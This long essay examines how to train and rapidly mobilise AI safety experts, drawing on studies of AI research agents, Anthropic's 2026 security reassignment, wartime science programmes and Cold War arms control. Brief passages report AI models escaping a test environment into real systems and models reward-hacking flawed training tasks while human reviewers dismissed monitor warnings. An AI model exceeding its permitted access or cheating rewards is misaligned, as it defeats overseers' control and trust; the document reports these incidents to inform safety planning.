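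Opus 4.8 did much worse when it had no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had six days, $3,000 of AI usage and additional computing power for each question. Those researchers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions and rejected both, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

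The agents handled all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed most of the faults they met, though nearly all of the study's collaborators had expected them to get stuck. Their weakness was judgement. One agent planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on an approach after five. The agents dropped promising ideas after small, weak tests and finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent. When AI reviewers pointed out serious flaws, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the research. Viet Nguyen, a human reviewer, complained that an agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed.

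Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers may have been harsher because they had already answered the questions in their own way and knew that AI had written the work. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures, so they weren't specific to one model. Kirgis and colleagues planned further tests with newer models, which may do better.

Because both studies relied mainly on Opus 4.8, the difference in results probably comes more from the tasks than from the model. An agent can now search for a training method that raises a known score, so a person who has learned only that skill is in a weak position. Deciding what to measure and noticing that an approach has failed were still valuable human skills in mid-2026. The human reviewers also used an ordinary research method to find the flaws, asking whether the evidence supported the conclusion.

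Part of alignment research may be hard to automate safely even with better AI agents. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that many important tasks have no clear test of success, and that people are bad at supervising them. Even an AI system that isn't trying to deceive anyone could produce convincing research with a serious error, which could lead a company to wrongly believe that its next model was safe. This is a good reason to train people who can find such errors. But Bowkis and colleagues expect both people and AI to miss some of them, so more human reviewers might not be enough.

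### Whether newcomers can catch up

The commenter on Bergal's essay who thought half of new entrants might always lag behind AI expected AI to outperform top human experts in about 2028. The argument is that newcomers who start behind AI and improve more slowly will never catch up. For example, on an imaginary scale of research ability, a newcomer who starts at 10 and gains 10 points a year never catches an AI system that starts at 20 and gains 15. An experienced researcher who starts at 50 and gains 5 points a year stays ahead of that system for three years. On this view, training programmes should already put less effort into attracting complete beginners.

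The newcomer might be able to manage AI agents instead of competing with them, but the commenter expected that to stop working too, because an agent could soon do the managing for anyone who knew too little about AI safety to add something. She might also struggle to find a mentor, since experienced researchers would gain little from working with her.

Measuring ability on a single scale makes the argument look stronger than it is. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the same agent was good at engineering but poor at choosing what to do next, so a newcomer could be far behind AI at the first and ahead of it at the second. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that capable people can also use AI to learn faster, and they don't need five years of research experience before they can contribute. The Anthropic study's lead author, who directed agents that beat 28 experienced researchers'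 ideas, did the work through the company's fellowship programme, which is meant partly for training.

It isn't clear how newcomers will acquire judgement if agents do most of the routine work. Researchers have traditionally learned to choose worthwhile experiments by running many that turned out not to be useful. Training programmes could ask beginners to predict an experiment's result before an agent runs it, or to find mistakes that a mentor has planted in an agent's report. Nobody seems to have tested whether these exercises teach judgement as effectively as doing the research by hand.

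The commenter agreed that the argument applies much less to policy and communication. An AI system may explain a test result more clearly than a new policy adviser, but that doesn't give it the trust she can build with officials over time. She still needs to keep her technical knowledge up to date, or she will confidently give them outdated answers.

Another participant thought that very little of the field's impact had come from research results. In this view, people in AI safety have done more good by helping others understand what is happening and what is at stake, and could do more by building tools that help companies or countries coordinate. If so, an AI system that outperforms new researchers would take over less of the field's useful work than the argument assumes, and programmes would have reason to train more writers, organisers and policy advisers.

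Research and public influence are hard to separate completely, though. Burnham's warning to MPs relied on an institute that tests models, and lawmakers listened to Jacob Coxon partly because he had worked on models. A newcomer who wants to advise ministers may therefore need to run some experiments herself, even if an agent could run them better, so that she can recognise when an agent's convincing report is wrong.

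## Mobilizing experts quickly in wars and crises

If many technical skills go out of date within a few years, it may be a mistake to train people early. The alternative is to wait until the need for safety experts is obvious to everyone, then recruit them all at once. This would avoid paying for years of training on the wrong problem, and the recruits would bring up-to-date skills from their old jobs. Two precedents are encouraging. The United States built an atomic bomb less than four years after it entered the Second World War, and Americans started getting Covid-19 vaccines within a year of the virus reaching the country.

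In both cases organisers put people with related skills to work on the new problem, under a core group that had money and authority, but they were building on what already existed.

### The years before Pearl Harbor

Britain began working on radar in early 1935, more than four years before the war. The Air Ministry had asked Robert Watson-Watt, who ran a government radio research station, whether a beam of radio waves could disable an aircraft. His colleague Arnold Wilkins calculated that it couldn't, but that an aircraft might reflect enough of a radio signal to be detected from the ground. They tested this in February with a BBC transmitter and a bomber, and it worked. By September 1939 there were about 20 radar stations along the coast, and the air force had practised using their reports to direct its fighters.

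Watson-Watt's staff already knew how radio waves travel through the atmosphere, so they could answer the ministry within weeks. If ministers had waited for the war to begin, they would have had about ten months to develop radar, build the stations and train the operators before the Battle of Britain.

American scientists also started early. In June 1940, as France was falling to Germany, a few science administrators led by Vannevar Bush asked President Roosevelt to put civilian scientists to work on weapons. Roosevelt approved their proposal and created the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC) on June 27 (Gross and Sampat 2022, *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*). This was 17 months before the attack on Pearl Harbor brought the country into the war.

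The committee had eight members, no other staff and no exact precedent, but its leaders already knew and trusted one another. Bush had been vice-president of MIT, and MIT's president, Karl Compton, joined him on the committee, as did the heads of Harvard and Bell Labs. Bush had also chaired a government committee on aeronautics, which gave him a model.

That summer the NDRC surveyed universities about their laboratories, staff and current research. Its officials used the list, nicknamed "the Bible", throughout the war. They preferred places that needed the fewest new people and the least new equipment, and awarded more than 200 contracts in the first year. In June 1941 Roosevelt made the committee part of a larger body, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which also covered medicine and did more to turn research into working equipment.

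According to *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19* (Gross and Sampat, 2021), the office's spending rose from $6.2 million in the financial year to June 1941 to $39.6 million the next year and $142.5 million the year after, and peaked at $167.5 million in the year to June 1945. The total was $536 million, or more than $9 billion in 2022 prices. The office never had more than about 1,500 staff, because universities and companies did most of the research.

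By October 1941, two months before Pearl Harbor, the office's projects had already engaged 78% of the country's top physicists and 52% of its top chemists, according to Gross and Sampat. The United States had used its 17 months of warning to find and organise the right people, which was cheap, and it spent most of the money only once it was at war.

Recruiting through personal contacts was quick but left people out. Senator Harley Kilgore complained that the office relied on elite institutions and on scientists its leaders already knew. He thought this kept out useful ideas and could delay results. Ten universities received more than 60% of the research money, and MIT alone received 23%.

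### Radar at MIT and the atomic bomb

Much of MIT's money went to radar. A British mission helped start this work in autumn 1940 by bringing over the cavity magnetron, which generates powerful microwaves and made much more precise radar possible. MIT's Radiation Laboratory, or Rad Lab, started work on November 10 with about 20 scientists, months before MIT had a final contract. By January they were testing radar sets on the roof. The lab eventually grew to about 4,000 people.

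Most of the recruits were physicists and electrical engineers, from professors to recent graduates. Probably few had worked with microwaves before, since the NDRC chose MIT partly because it had a handful of people with that experience. But the recruits already understood the physics of radio waves and knew how to run experiments, so they only had to learn a new application of what they knew.

Passing know-how to people outside the lab was harder. The scientists had expected manufacturers to copy their prototypes, but few companies had ever made anything similar, so the companies sent engineers to the Rad Lab to learn in person. Soldiers who tested new equipment without help often misused it or drew the wrong conclusions, and the OSRD ended up sending scientists into the field with it.

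The atomic bomb took longer. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938 and 1939. In October 1939, after the physicists Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein urged him to act, Roosevelt set up a committee to study it. The NDRC took over the work in 1940 and at first spent a few hundred thousand dollars on it, although its leaders disagreed about whether fission had any military use. In late 1941 the OSRD expanded the research at Columbia, Berkeley and Chicago under Harold Urey, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton. All three had already won Nobel prizes and had university laboratories to work in.

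By the time the army's Manhattan Project took over on May 1, 1943, the OSRD had placed more than 100 contracts for fission research, worth $19 million in total. Researchers in Chicago had produced a controlled chain reaction, and the office had narrowed the possible ways of making material for a bomb from five to three. The army could then build on a huge scale. *Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations*, by D'Souza, Hoyt and colleagues, puts the Manhattan Project's cost at $37 billion in 2023 dollars. The project employed more than 100,000 people at its peak, most of whom built or ran the plants.

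Some wartime research came too late despite generous support. The OSRD's medical committee supported tests of more than 14,000 compounds against malaria, which led to an excellent drug, chloroquine, but not in time for the war. Soldiers instead took atabrine, which had been on sale before the war. Chemists also failed to make synthetic penicillin, although some had promised it within months. Soldiers received penicillin made from a mould that companies had learned to grow in huge quantities. Alexander Fleming had reported the mould's effect on bacteria in 1929. In both cases, the wartime effort got an existing discovery to the people who needed it but did not produce a new one in time.

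### Covid-19 vaccines

The American vaccine programme, Operation Warp Speed, was also quick because it built on earlier discoveries. The government launched it in May 2020 and modelled it on the Manhattan Project. D'Souza and colleagues describe how Moncef Slaoui, who had run vaccines at the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, led the science while an army general, Gustave Perna, ran operations. They had about $18 billion and could make most decisions without asking permission. They backed six vaccines and paid for factories before anyone knew which vaccines would work. Pfizer and Moderna completed their clinical trials in ten months, whereas a new vaccine usually takes ten years or more to develop.

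But scientists had done much of the groundwork before the pandemic. Over the previous decade, publicly funded researchers had studied coronaviruses, ways to stabilise proteins, and ways to deliver mRNA, the genetic instructions that these vaccines carry into cells. Marginal Revolution's *What Operation Warp Speed Did, Didn’t and Can’t Do* (2022) argues that the programme made no scientific discoveries and used advances that had taken decades of public and private research.

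Manufacturing was slower than the trials. Pfizer and Moderna had each agreed to deliver 200 million doses by March 2021, but by the end of January only 63 million had arrived. The companies were short of workers as well as factory capacity and supplies. Equipment could be bought before a vaccine was approved, but only a limited number of people knew how to run it. The State Department sped up visas for technicians and engineers to do critical jobs at the plants, presumably because training new ones would have taken too long.

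Gross (2021) estimates that about 75% of the federal money he examined for pandemic research went to vaccines. Most of the funding came from BARDA, an agency that develops medical products for emergencies, which provided $26 billion. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research, provided $4 billion. Gross and Sampat report that the NIH was slower to turn to Covid-19, partly because of its usual procedures for reviewing grants. In the Second World War, the OSRD could review a project within a week and let researchers start on the basis of a letter. The country had far more scientists in 2020 than in 1940, but they still needed funding quickly. AI safety organisations that take eight months to fill a post would have similar trouble putting experts to work in a crisis.

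A surge is also hard to sustain. Slaoui left in February 2021, and Operation Warp Speed soon returned to ordinary bureaucratic procedures and struggled to respond to new variants of the virus. The OSRD's deputy director found that nothing could hold his organisation together after the war, although some wartime scientists later advised on arms control. If the critical period for AI lasts several years, people who join in the first months may return to their old jobs before it ends.

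### How quickly a cadre can grow

Suppose an AI emergency begins and each experienced safety researcher can train three newcomers every six months. If only the original researchers can train people, a group of 100 grows to 400 after six months and 700 after a year. A group of 25 grows to only 175 after a year. Starting with 75 more experienced people therefore means having 525 more people a year later.

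A surge grows much faster if newcomers soon start training others. If they could start after six months, the cadre of 100 would become 1,600 people after a year instead of 700. The Rad Lab must have benefited from this, because with its 20 founders doing all the training at the same rate, it would have had only 560 people by May 1945, rather than thousands. Many of its recruits were probably experienced enough to lead a group almost at once. Recruits to AI safety may not be ready so quickly, because it usually takes several years to become a research lead.

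Training also takes the cadre away from its own work. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of an operating system at IBM in the 1960s, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Experienced staff have to stop and teach the newcomers, someone has to divide up the work again, and everyone has more colleagues to keep informed. If everyone on a team needs to talk to everyone else, doubling the team from 10 people to 20 increases the number of pairs who need to talk from 45 to 190.

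Suppose the cadre of 100 spends half its time training newcomers, who contribute nothing for six months and then half as much as an expert. In each of the first six months, the group does 50 person-months of work instead of 100, so by the end of the sixth it is 300 person-months behind. From the seventh month, the first 300 newcomers add 150 person-months a month, which raises the monthly total to 200 even though the cadre is still training the next group. The group makes up the lost work by the end of the ninth month. If the company has to make its decision in the fourth month, it would have been better off without the newcomers.

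Brooks was thinking of a single project whose parts depend closely on one another. His argument applies less when people can work separately, as the chemists who tested malaria drugs could. The Rad Lab worked on more than 100 radar systems, which probably helped thousands of people work there without slowing each other down. In AI safety, a hundred newcomers could each check different transcripts for signs of bad behaviour, but they could hardly all help work out why one training run went wrong.

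### The engineers Anthropic moved in spring 2026

Anthropic carried out a small surge before that summer's incidents. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that in early April the security team thought the company's exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. The company temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and some researchers to safeguards and security. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

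The effort left fewer people and programs with permanent access to systems containing customer data or models. Anthropic also set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Much of this work is ordinary software engineering, and the engineers already knew the company. The security team could direct them, and Anthropic could move its own employees without recruiting anyone. A government institute would have none of these advantages if it tried to borrow 150 engineers from industry.

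This is fairly good evidence that a lab can quickly move engineers onto well-defined security work, though only Anthropic has judged the results. It is much weaker evidence that a lab could do the same for alignment research, because an engineer who can close an unnecessary account may not know how to find out whether a model is hiding its intentions.

Anthropic admits that its security effort also overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations. In July the company reported that its models had got into real computer systems from an outside test environment where someone had mistakenly left internet access open. More engineers would have helped only if someone had thought to assign them to those tests.

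Inexperienced reviewers might also dismiss warnings that are correct. Anthropic uses automated monitors to look for flaws in its training tasks, such as ways for a model to earn a reward by cheating. In some cases human reviewers wrongly dismissed the monitors' warnings as false alarms, so models trained on flawed tasks for longer than they should have. These reviewers may have had nothing to do with the reassignment. But if people familiar with the work can make this mistake, a surge of newcomers could make it more often, and the cadre would have to check their decisions.

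### Who could join an AI safety surge

Frontier labs are the obvious source of recruits. If the four labs that Glass.ai studied moved a tenth of their other staff to safety work, they would add about 1,000 people, or nearly three for each safety specialist they already have. In the illustration above, a cadre can train recruits at that ratio in six months, but only by giving up a lot of its own work. The actual number of recruits would also depend on how many of the labs' staff have suitable technical skills.

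Security specialists from banks or intelligence agencies could contain a model and trace what it had broken into. Experimental scientists could check whether a test was fair, and biologists could judge whether a model's answer would really help someone make a dangerous virus. Air crash investigators know how to reconstruct an accident and interview nervous staff, though they would have to learn to read an AI agent's transcripts. Drug and nuclear regulators have experience inspecting companies that know more than they do.

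The experts' employers would have to release them. More than 10 million Americans served in the armed forces during the Second World War, and scientists worked intensely because they had friends and relatives at the front. Even so, several companies refused the National Defense Research Committee's first contracts, which gave the government control over patents, until it offered better terms. An AI company may be just as unwilling to lend its best engineers to a government institute while its competitors keep theirs. It might agree more readily if the terms already covered trade secrets, pay and the engineers' return.

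Whether a surge is worth trying also depends on the kind of problem. D'Souza and colleagues think crash programmes suit urgent problems with a concrete technical goal. They suggest cancer research may be a poor candidate, because it may need many fundamental discoveries that build on one another. Securing a lab's computers is a concrete goal, like producing a vaccine from a known technology, but making sure an AI system far more capable than people does what its makers intend may be more like curing cancer. If researchers still lack the basic ideas when the emergency comes, thousands of extra engineers may not supply them in time. The same concern led Ord to include serial depth among his reasons to start early.

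### What has to be ready beforehand

Waiting until the need is plain works only if somebody recognises it. Roosevelt needed physicists to tell him that fission could be important, and even the scientists on the NDRC disagreed about it. An early sign of danger from AI may be an odd test result that only a few people understand. Those people have to be working already, with access to the models and contacts who will take their calls.

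The experienced researchers who would direct newcomers also have to be ready in advance, because they take years to train. Evaluators who can reach a conclusion within days must be ready too, since a company deciding whether to switch off a model can't wait for a six-month course. Secure computers and access agreements also take time to arrange. UK ministers set up a taskforce in a hurry in 2023, but it needed years to become an institute that could test a new model within a week.

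Labs can leave more of the engineering until later. Once someone has decided what to fix, product engineers can close security holes, build monitoring software and run tests that others have designed. AI agents could do some of this too. Officials can also bring in extra lawyers and inspectors, as long as a few people who understand AI can explain what the rules need to achieve.

Preparing for a surge need not cost much. A government could compile its own version of the NDRC's list, recording which engineers, scientists and investigators could help, how soon their employers would release them, and who would direct them. It could agree on contracts in advance and authorize an official to spend money immediately. Gross and Sampat suggest building emergency research grants or contracts into existing agencies, or creating a special agency that the government would activate in a crisis.

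A larger cadre costs more than a list, but its members can do research and testing while they wait, which is useful even if the emergency comes much later than expected or never comes. An engineer on the list can spend those years building ordinary products, as long as someone occasionally checks that she is still willing to help and that her employer would still release her.

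## The arms control experts of the Cold War

Most of the scientists who built radar sets and the atomic bomb went back to ordinary research after 1945. Some kept advising the government on weapons, and others campaigned to control them. Together with economists and political scientists, they formed what Emanuel Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, calls an epistemic community for nuclear arms control. They already had a theory, a government agency and regular contact with Soviet colleagues when the United States and the Soviet Union signed a partial test ban in 1963 and limits on missiles in 1972.

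### From wartime laboratories to the White House

Veterans of the Manhattan Project founded the Federation of American Scientists and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists within months of Hiroshima. Their first attempt to influence policy failed. In 1946 the United States proposed placing all its production of atomic weapons under an international authority, and physicists such as J. Robert Oppenheimer helped design the controls. The Soviet Union wanted to ban the bomb before arranging the controls, but the Americans insisted on having the controls first. Eleven years of talks produced no agreement, according to Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*.

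In July 1957 scientists from both sides met in the Canadian village of Pugwash for the first of a long series of private conferences. In October the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and a month later President Eisenhower set up the President's Science Advisory Committee. He had been hearing from Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence of the Livermore weapons laboratory, who wanted nuclear testing to continue, but many of the committee's members disagreed.

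The committee began with 18 members, and a few of them did much of the work on a test ban. Hans Bethe chaired a panel on whether the United States could detect Soviet tests, and Lloyd Berkner chaired one on improving seismology. James Fisk led the American delegation to technical talks in 1958 and 1959, and Robert Bacher was also a delegate in 1958. Jerome Wiesner became President Kennedy's science adviser.

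Bethe's panel reported in April 1958, only five months after Eisenhower created the committee. But many of these advisers had worked on weapons or radar since the war, and Adler notes that service in a wartime laboratory was a useful qualification for the job.

### The summer of 1960

The physicists understood the weapons but had no agreed theory of what arms control was for. In the summer of 1960 several of them, including Bethe and Wiesner, met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with strategists such as the economist Thomas Schelling and the young political scientist Morton Halperin. Arms Control Wonk's *Endless Summer* (2012) also lists Louis Sohn, an expert on international law. That autumn the journal Daedalus devoted an issue to arms control. Its contributors disagreed widely, and the psychologist Erich Fromm argued for unilateral disarmament. Adler reports that an enlarged edition sold out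 its printing of 20,000 copies, which was unheard-of for such a specialised book.

Schelling and Halperin brought the new ideas together in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). They argued that enemies share some interests, and that arms control should help avoid wars neither side wants, reduce the cost and danger of the arms race, and limit the violence if war comes. They thought arms control and military strategy should have much the same aims. Arms Control Wonk's *Heroes of Arms Control* (2019) stresses that Schelling and Halperin set no final goal such as abolishing nuclear weapons.

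Their reasoning sometimes led to odd conclusions, such as that a country could be safer when its enemy's weapons were harder to destroy, even if the enemy had just as many of them. If a surprise attack could destroy all of a country's bombers on the ground, each side would be tempted to strike first in a crisis. Missiles hidden in submarines would remove that temptation, because the victim could always strike back.

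While writing their book, Schelling and Halperin tried out chapters on a seminar run jointly by Harvard and MIT. Several of its members then joined the Kennedy administration, including McGeorge Bundy, the new national security adviser. Schelling recalled that officials had the book within two weeks of the inauguration, according to the Weatherhead Center for International Affairs' *The Power of Restraint in the “Golden Age” of Arms Control*. Experts who don't already know the officials they want to advise can't expect to be read so quickly.

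In September 1961 Kennedy's administration created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. It gave specialists permanent jobs in government, which until then had mostly borrowed them from universities and laboratories for a few months at a time. Its director, William Foster, was soon negotiating with the Soviets about how to verify a ban on nuclear tests.

### Telling a nuclear test from an earthquake

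If a nuclear bomb explodes deep enough underground, no radioactive dust escapes, and other countries can detect the test only from the shaking of the ground. The first contained underground test, Rainier, took place in Nevada in September 1957 and released as much energy as 1,700 tons of TNT. About ten earthquakes a day produce seismic waves similar in size to Rainier's (Richards and Zavales, 1996, *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*).

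Rainier was the only such test that Bethe's panel could study. The panel concluded that 24 stations in the Soviet Union, together with mobile inspection teams, could detect explosions down to one or two kilotons. Teller complained that the panel had ignored deliberate cheating. Richards and Zavales criticize the panel for also judging whether the risks of a ban were politically acceptable, even though it included no diplomats or political scientists.

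In July and August 1958, experts from eight countries met in Geneva to design a monitoring system. They had one accepted way to tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes rock outward in all directions, so the first wave to arrive should lift the ground at every distant station. In an earthquake, rock slips along a crack, and at some stations the ground first moves down.

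A more sensitive system needed more stations. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of events equivalent to one kiloton or more would take about 650 stations. The Soviets proposed 100 to 110. William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested 160 to 170 land stations and ten ships, which he thought could identify 90% of events of five kilotons or more. The conference recommended a system based on his plan. It would have left between 20 and 100 unexplained events a year, and the experts couldn't agree on who would decide which ones to inspect.

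Two months later the Americans carried out more underground tests, and in January 1959 they told the Soviets that the new data made the Geneva system look much weaker. It would identify 90% of events only above about 20 kilotons. The Soviets eventually agreed to discuss the data, and at the end of 1959 the two delegations proposed different formulas for how strongly an explosion of a given size shakes the ground:

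American: M = 3.65 + log Y

Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

M is the seismic magnitude and Y is the yield in kilotons. At 20 kilotons the formulas nearly agree, giving magnitudes of about 4.95 and 5.07. At one kiloton log Y is zero, so the Americans expected a magnitude of 3.65 and the Soviets expected 4.2, with waves about three and a half times as large. Because small earthquakes are far more common than bigger ones, this gap led to very different estimates of how many earthquakes a year were larger than a one-kiloton test. The Americans estimated 25,000 and the Soviets 3,000.

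Much of the difference came from choices about which measurements to trust. The Soviets left out readings from stations 1,100 to 2,500 kilometres away, where the structure of the Earth weakens the waves. There were real scientific arguments both for leaving these readings out and for keeping them, but Barth found that every scientist's position matched his nationality. He found no sign that the American government had told its scientists to disagree, or that the Soviets didn't believe what they said. The evidence was uncertain enough that honest people could interpret it in the way that suited their governments.

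Bethe strongly supported a test ban, yet at the 1959 talks he went against his own political hopes by helping to present a theory of how to cheat on one. If a bomb goes off in a large enough underground cavity, the surrounding rock springs back instead of breaking, and the waves that reach distant stations are much weaker. The physicist Albert Latter calculated that they could be up to 300 times weaker. Berkner's panel thought the explosion could probably be made to look about ten times smaller. Such a cavity was also very hard to dig. In 1962 American engineers planned one for a tiny 0.1-kiloton explosion, expecting it to take a year and cost $3.2 million. Richards and Zavales report that by 1965 they had spent more than that and had not begun the cavity itself.

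### Better seismology and no ban

Berkner's panel wanted much more research and outlined budgets of about $18 million a year, compared with about $0.7 million a year in national support for American seismology before 1960. The Defense Department started the Vela programme in September 1959, and most of the money went to its seismic research, called Vela Uniform. Spending on seismology came to $202 million before 1970, according to the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997). That is an average of about $20 million a year, not adjusted for inflation.

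Vela paid for a network of about 125 standard stations, most of them outside the United States. Researchers found that instruments in deep boreholes were five to ten times as sensitive. Better records also cut the estimated number of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40. The network's earthquake records also supported the theory that the Earth's crust consists of moving plates.

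Some of the new results made a ban look harder to check. In December 1961 the Americans exploded a three-kiloton bomb in a salt dome in New Mexico. Stations as far away as Japan and Sweden detected it, but seismologists calculated its depth as about 130 kilometres, when it was actually about 350 metres. Monitors using criteria the Soviets had proposed would have classified it as an earthquake.

A proposal from 1960 rested on an even bigger misunderstanding. The United States suggested banning underground tests above magnitude 4.75, which its experts thought meant about 20 kilotons, and the Soviets accepted the threshold. Seismologists later found that this magnitude corresponds to about 10 kilotons at the Nevada test site but only about 2.5 at the main Soviet site, where the rock carries seismic waves better. Neither government knew that the treaty would have restricted the Soviet Union much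 more than the United States.

Meanwhile the negotiators haggled over inspections. The Americans had asked for 20 a year in the Soviet Union and came down to between eight and ten. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered two or three because he feared that inspectors would spy. American critics feared that the Soviets would cheat. They could point to September 1961, when the Soviet Union broke a three-year pause in testing with a huge series of explosions that it had plainly prepared in advance.

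In July 1963 the two sides gave up on banning underground tests and agreed with Britain to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The text was almost identical to a Western draft from the previous August. It contained nothing on verification, the experts' hardest problem, because each country could watch for the banned tests from outside the other's territory.

Kennedy also had to make concessions to win his generals' support. The Joint Chiefs of Staff endorsed the treaty on condition that underground testing continued, that the weapons laboratories kept modern facilities, and that the United States stayed ready to resume testing in the atmosphere. The Senate approved it in September by 80 votes to 19. Fallout declined sharply, but over the next three decades six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, or about one a week.

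The method that would have helped most, comparing the waves an event sends along the Earth's surface with those it sends through the deep interior, came too late. When the interior waves are the same size, an earthquake's surface waves are on average more than six times as strong as an explosion's. Seismologists published some of the key results only in 1963. By the late 1960s they could identify events well enough to meet the standard that American negotiators had wanted in 1963. In 1959 the Air Force seismologist Carl Romney had told Congress that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton test, but the true number turned out to be about zero.

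A full ban took until 1996 because there were obstacles besides detection. The weapons laboratories wanted to keep testing, and officials who agreed could always ask for a little more certainty. *The politics of verification* describes how technical arguments served this purpose in talks between 1982 and 1990. In Columbia University's *Ear to the Ground, Listening for Nuclear Blasts*, a seismologist who worked on detecting Soviet tests recalls resistance from "exceedingly conservative people", particularly at the defence research agency that ran Vela.

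That agency's yearly budget for seismic research fell from $31 million in 1970 to $8 million in 1979, though part of the fall may reflect the completion of expensive equipment. Meanwhile, an international Group of Scientific Experts formed in 1976 and spent 20 years developing a worldwide system to detect underground tests, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Science and Advocacy Ended Dangerous Nuclear Testing in the United States*. Governments could then build on existing technical work when they negotiated a full ban in the 1990s.

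### Missile defence and the treaty of 1972

In the 1960s both superpowers were developing missiles to shoot down other missiles. Many arms control experts thought this was dangerous, for reasons that followed from Schelling's argument about surprise attacks. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 missiles and a defence that can stop 90. The defence hardly matters if the enemy launches all 1,000. But if a country strikes first and destroys 900 of its enemy's missiles, only 100 are left to retaliate, and the defence can stop all but ten. A defence that is almost useless against a full attack could therefore make it more tempting to strike first. The other country would probably respond by building more missiles.

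Two American scientists, Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann, took a paper on this problem to a Pugwash conference in India in early 1964. A smaller Soviet-American group around the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty began meeting the next year and continued for a decade. At first, Soviet leaders found it strange to object to a weapon that only defended people. In 1967, President Johnson and his defence secretary argued against missile defences to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, who rejected their argument. Five years later his government signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which tightly limited such defences, and an interim agreement that froze the number of long-range missile launchers.

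Adler claims that the American experts supplied the ideas behind the ABM treaty. In his account, they worked out the theory at home, the government made it the American negotiating position, and the ideas then spread to the Soviet Union. He also found that the experts didn't have to agree on everything. They belonged to several factions, which cooperated against rivals such as those who wanted to be able to fight and win a nuclear war.

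The best evidence from the Soviet side comes from Matthew Evangelista, who used Russian archives and interviews for his book *Unarmed Forces*. In *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (2023), he quotes a Soviet assessment of Pugwash from September 1972, which states that governments had used several of the conferences' proposals in treaties. Mikhail Millionshchikov, the physicist whose papers contain the document, listed the test ban and the ABM treaty among the results. He was a leading figure in Soviet Pugwash and was reporting to his own academy of sciences, so he had good reason to overstate the conferences' influence. But the document shows that Soviet scientists saw themselves as a channel to their government.

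Evangelista adds that Soviet scientists had privileged access to leaders because they were respected, whereas American scientists had to compete with many other groups. A good argument that convinced the right physicist could therefore influence Soviet policy, but it could also have no effect if the leader wasn't interested.

### Interests, crises and leaders

A sceptic can explain both agreements without giving the experts much credit. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev into compromise, and fallout had already made atmospheric testing unpopular. By 1972 the Soviet Union had roughly caught up with the United States in long-range missiles and wanted to make that equality official. Adler himself lists other Soviet motives, including fear of American technology and a desire to improve relations with the West and save money. Politics could also delay the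 experts' work. The two governments were about to announce missile talks in August 1968 when Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia, and the talks began only in November 1969.

These explanations account well for the timing of the agreements, but less well for their content. Fear after Cuba made some agreement likely, and the West had already proposed its draft. The wish to save money could have led to cuts in almost any weapon, so it doesn't explain why two rivals would agree to leave their own cities open to attack, an idea that had sounded absurd to Kosygin in 1967. Experts probably had their greatest effect on which agreements seemed sensible once leaders wanted one.

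The end of the Cold War set off a similar argument. Some people credit President Reagan's military spending. Abrams (2001), reviewing Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces*, agrees with Evangelista that scientists and doctors helped shape Soviet policy, including the halt to nuclear testing that Mikhail Gorbachev announced in 1985. Abrams had helped lead one of the doctors' groups, so he isn't neutral. In 1986 an American environmental group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences installed seismometers near the main Soviet test site, something diplomats had argued about since 1958. But this required Gorbachev's permission, which no earlier Soviet leader had given.

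The experts also helped run the arms race. Bethe had worked on the hydrogen bomb, and Herbert York, another member of Eisenhower's committee, had been the first director of Livermore. Schelling told an interviewer that he didn't mind being called a Cold Warrior, because he wanted deterrence to work in both directions. One critic at the time called such people "new civilian militarists". In 1970 The Harvard Crimson argued that arms control mostly protected the power of the two countries that already had large arsenals. These critics get some support from the 1972 agreements, which left both sides free to put several warheads on each missile. The number of warheads then rose steeply. AI safety researchers at frontier labs face a similar charge, that they are helping the race to build more powerful AI.

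### Soviet warheads in 1991

In August 1991 hardliners tried to overthrow Gorbachev, and by the end of the year the Soviet Union had broken up. Its nuclear weapons were spread across Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. At Harvard's Center for Science and International Affairs, a team that included the physicist Ashton Carter studied who would control them and how they might be lost or stolen. The team published *Soviet Nuclear Fission* in November 1991.

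That same month, Carter briefed Senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican. An earlier plan for $1 billion in aid to the Soviet Union had just collapsed in Congress. Within days of the briefings, the Senate voted 86 to 8 to let the Defense Department spend up to $400 million on securing and destroying Soviet weapons, and the president signed the law on December 12. Carter went to the Pentagon in 1993 and helped run the programme. By the end of 1996, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had sent all their warheads to Russia.

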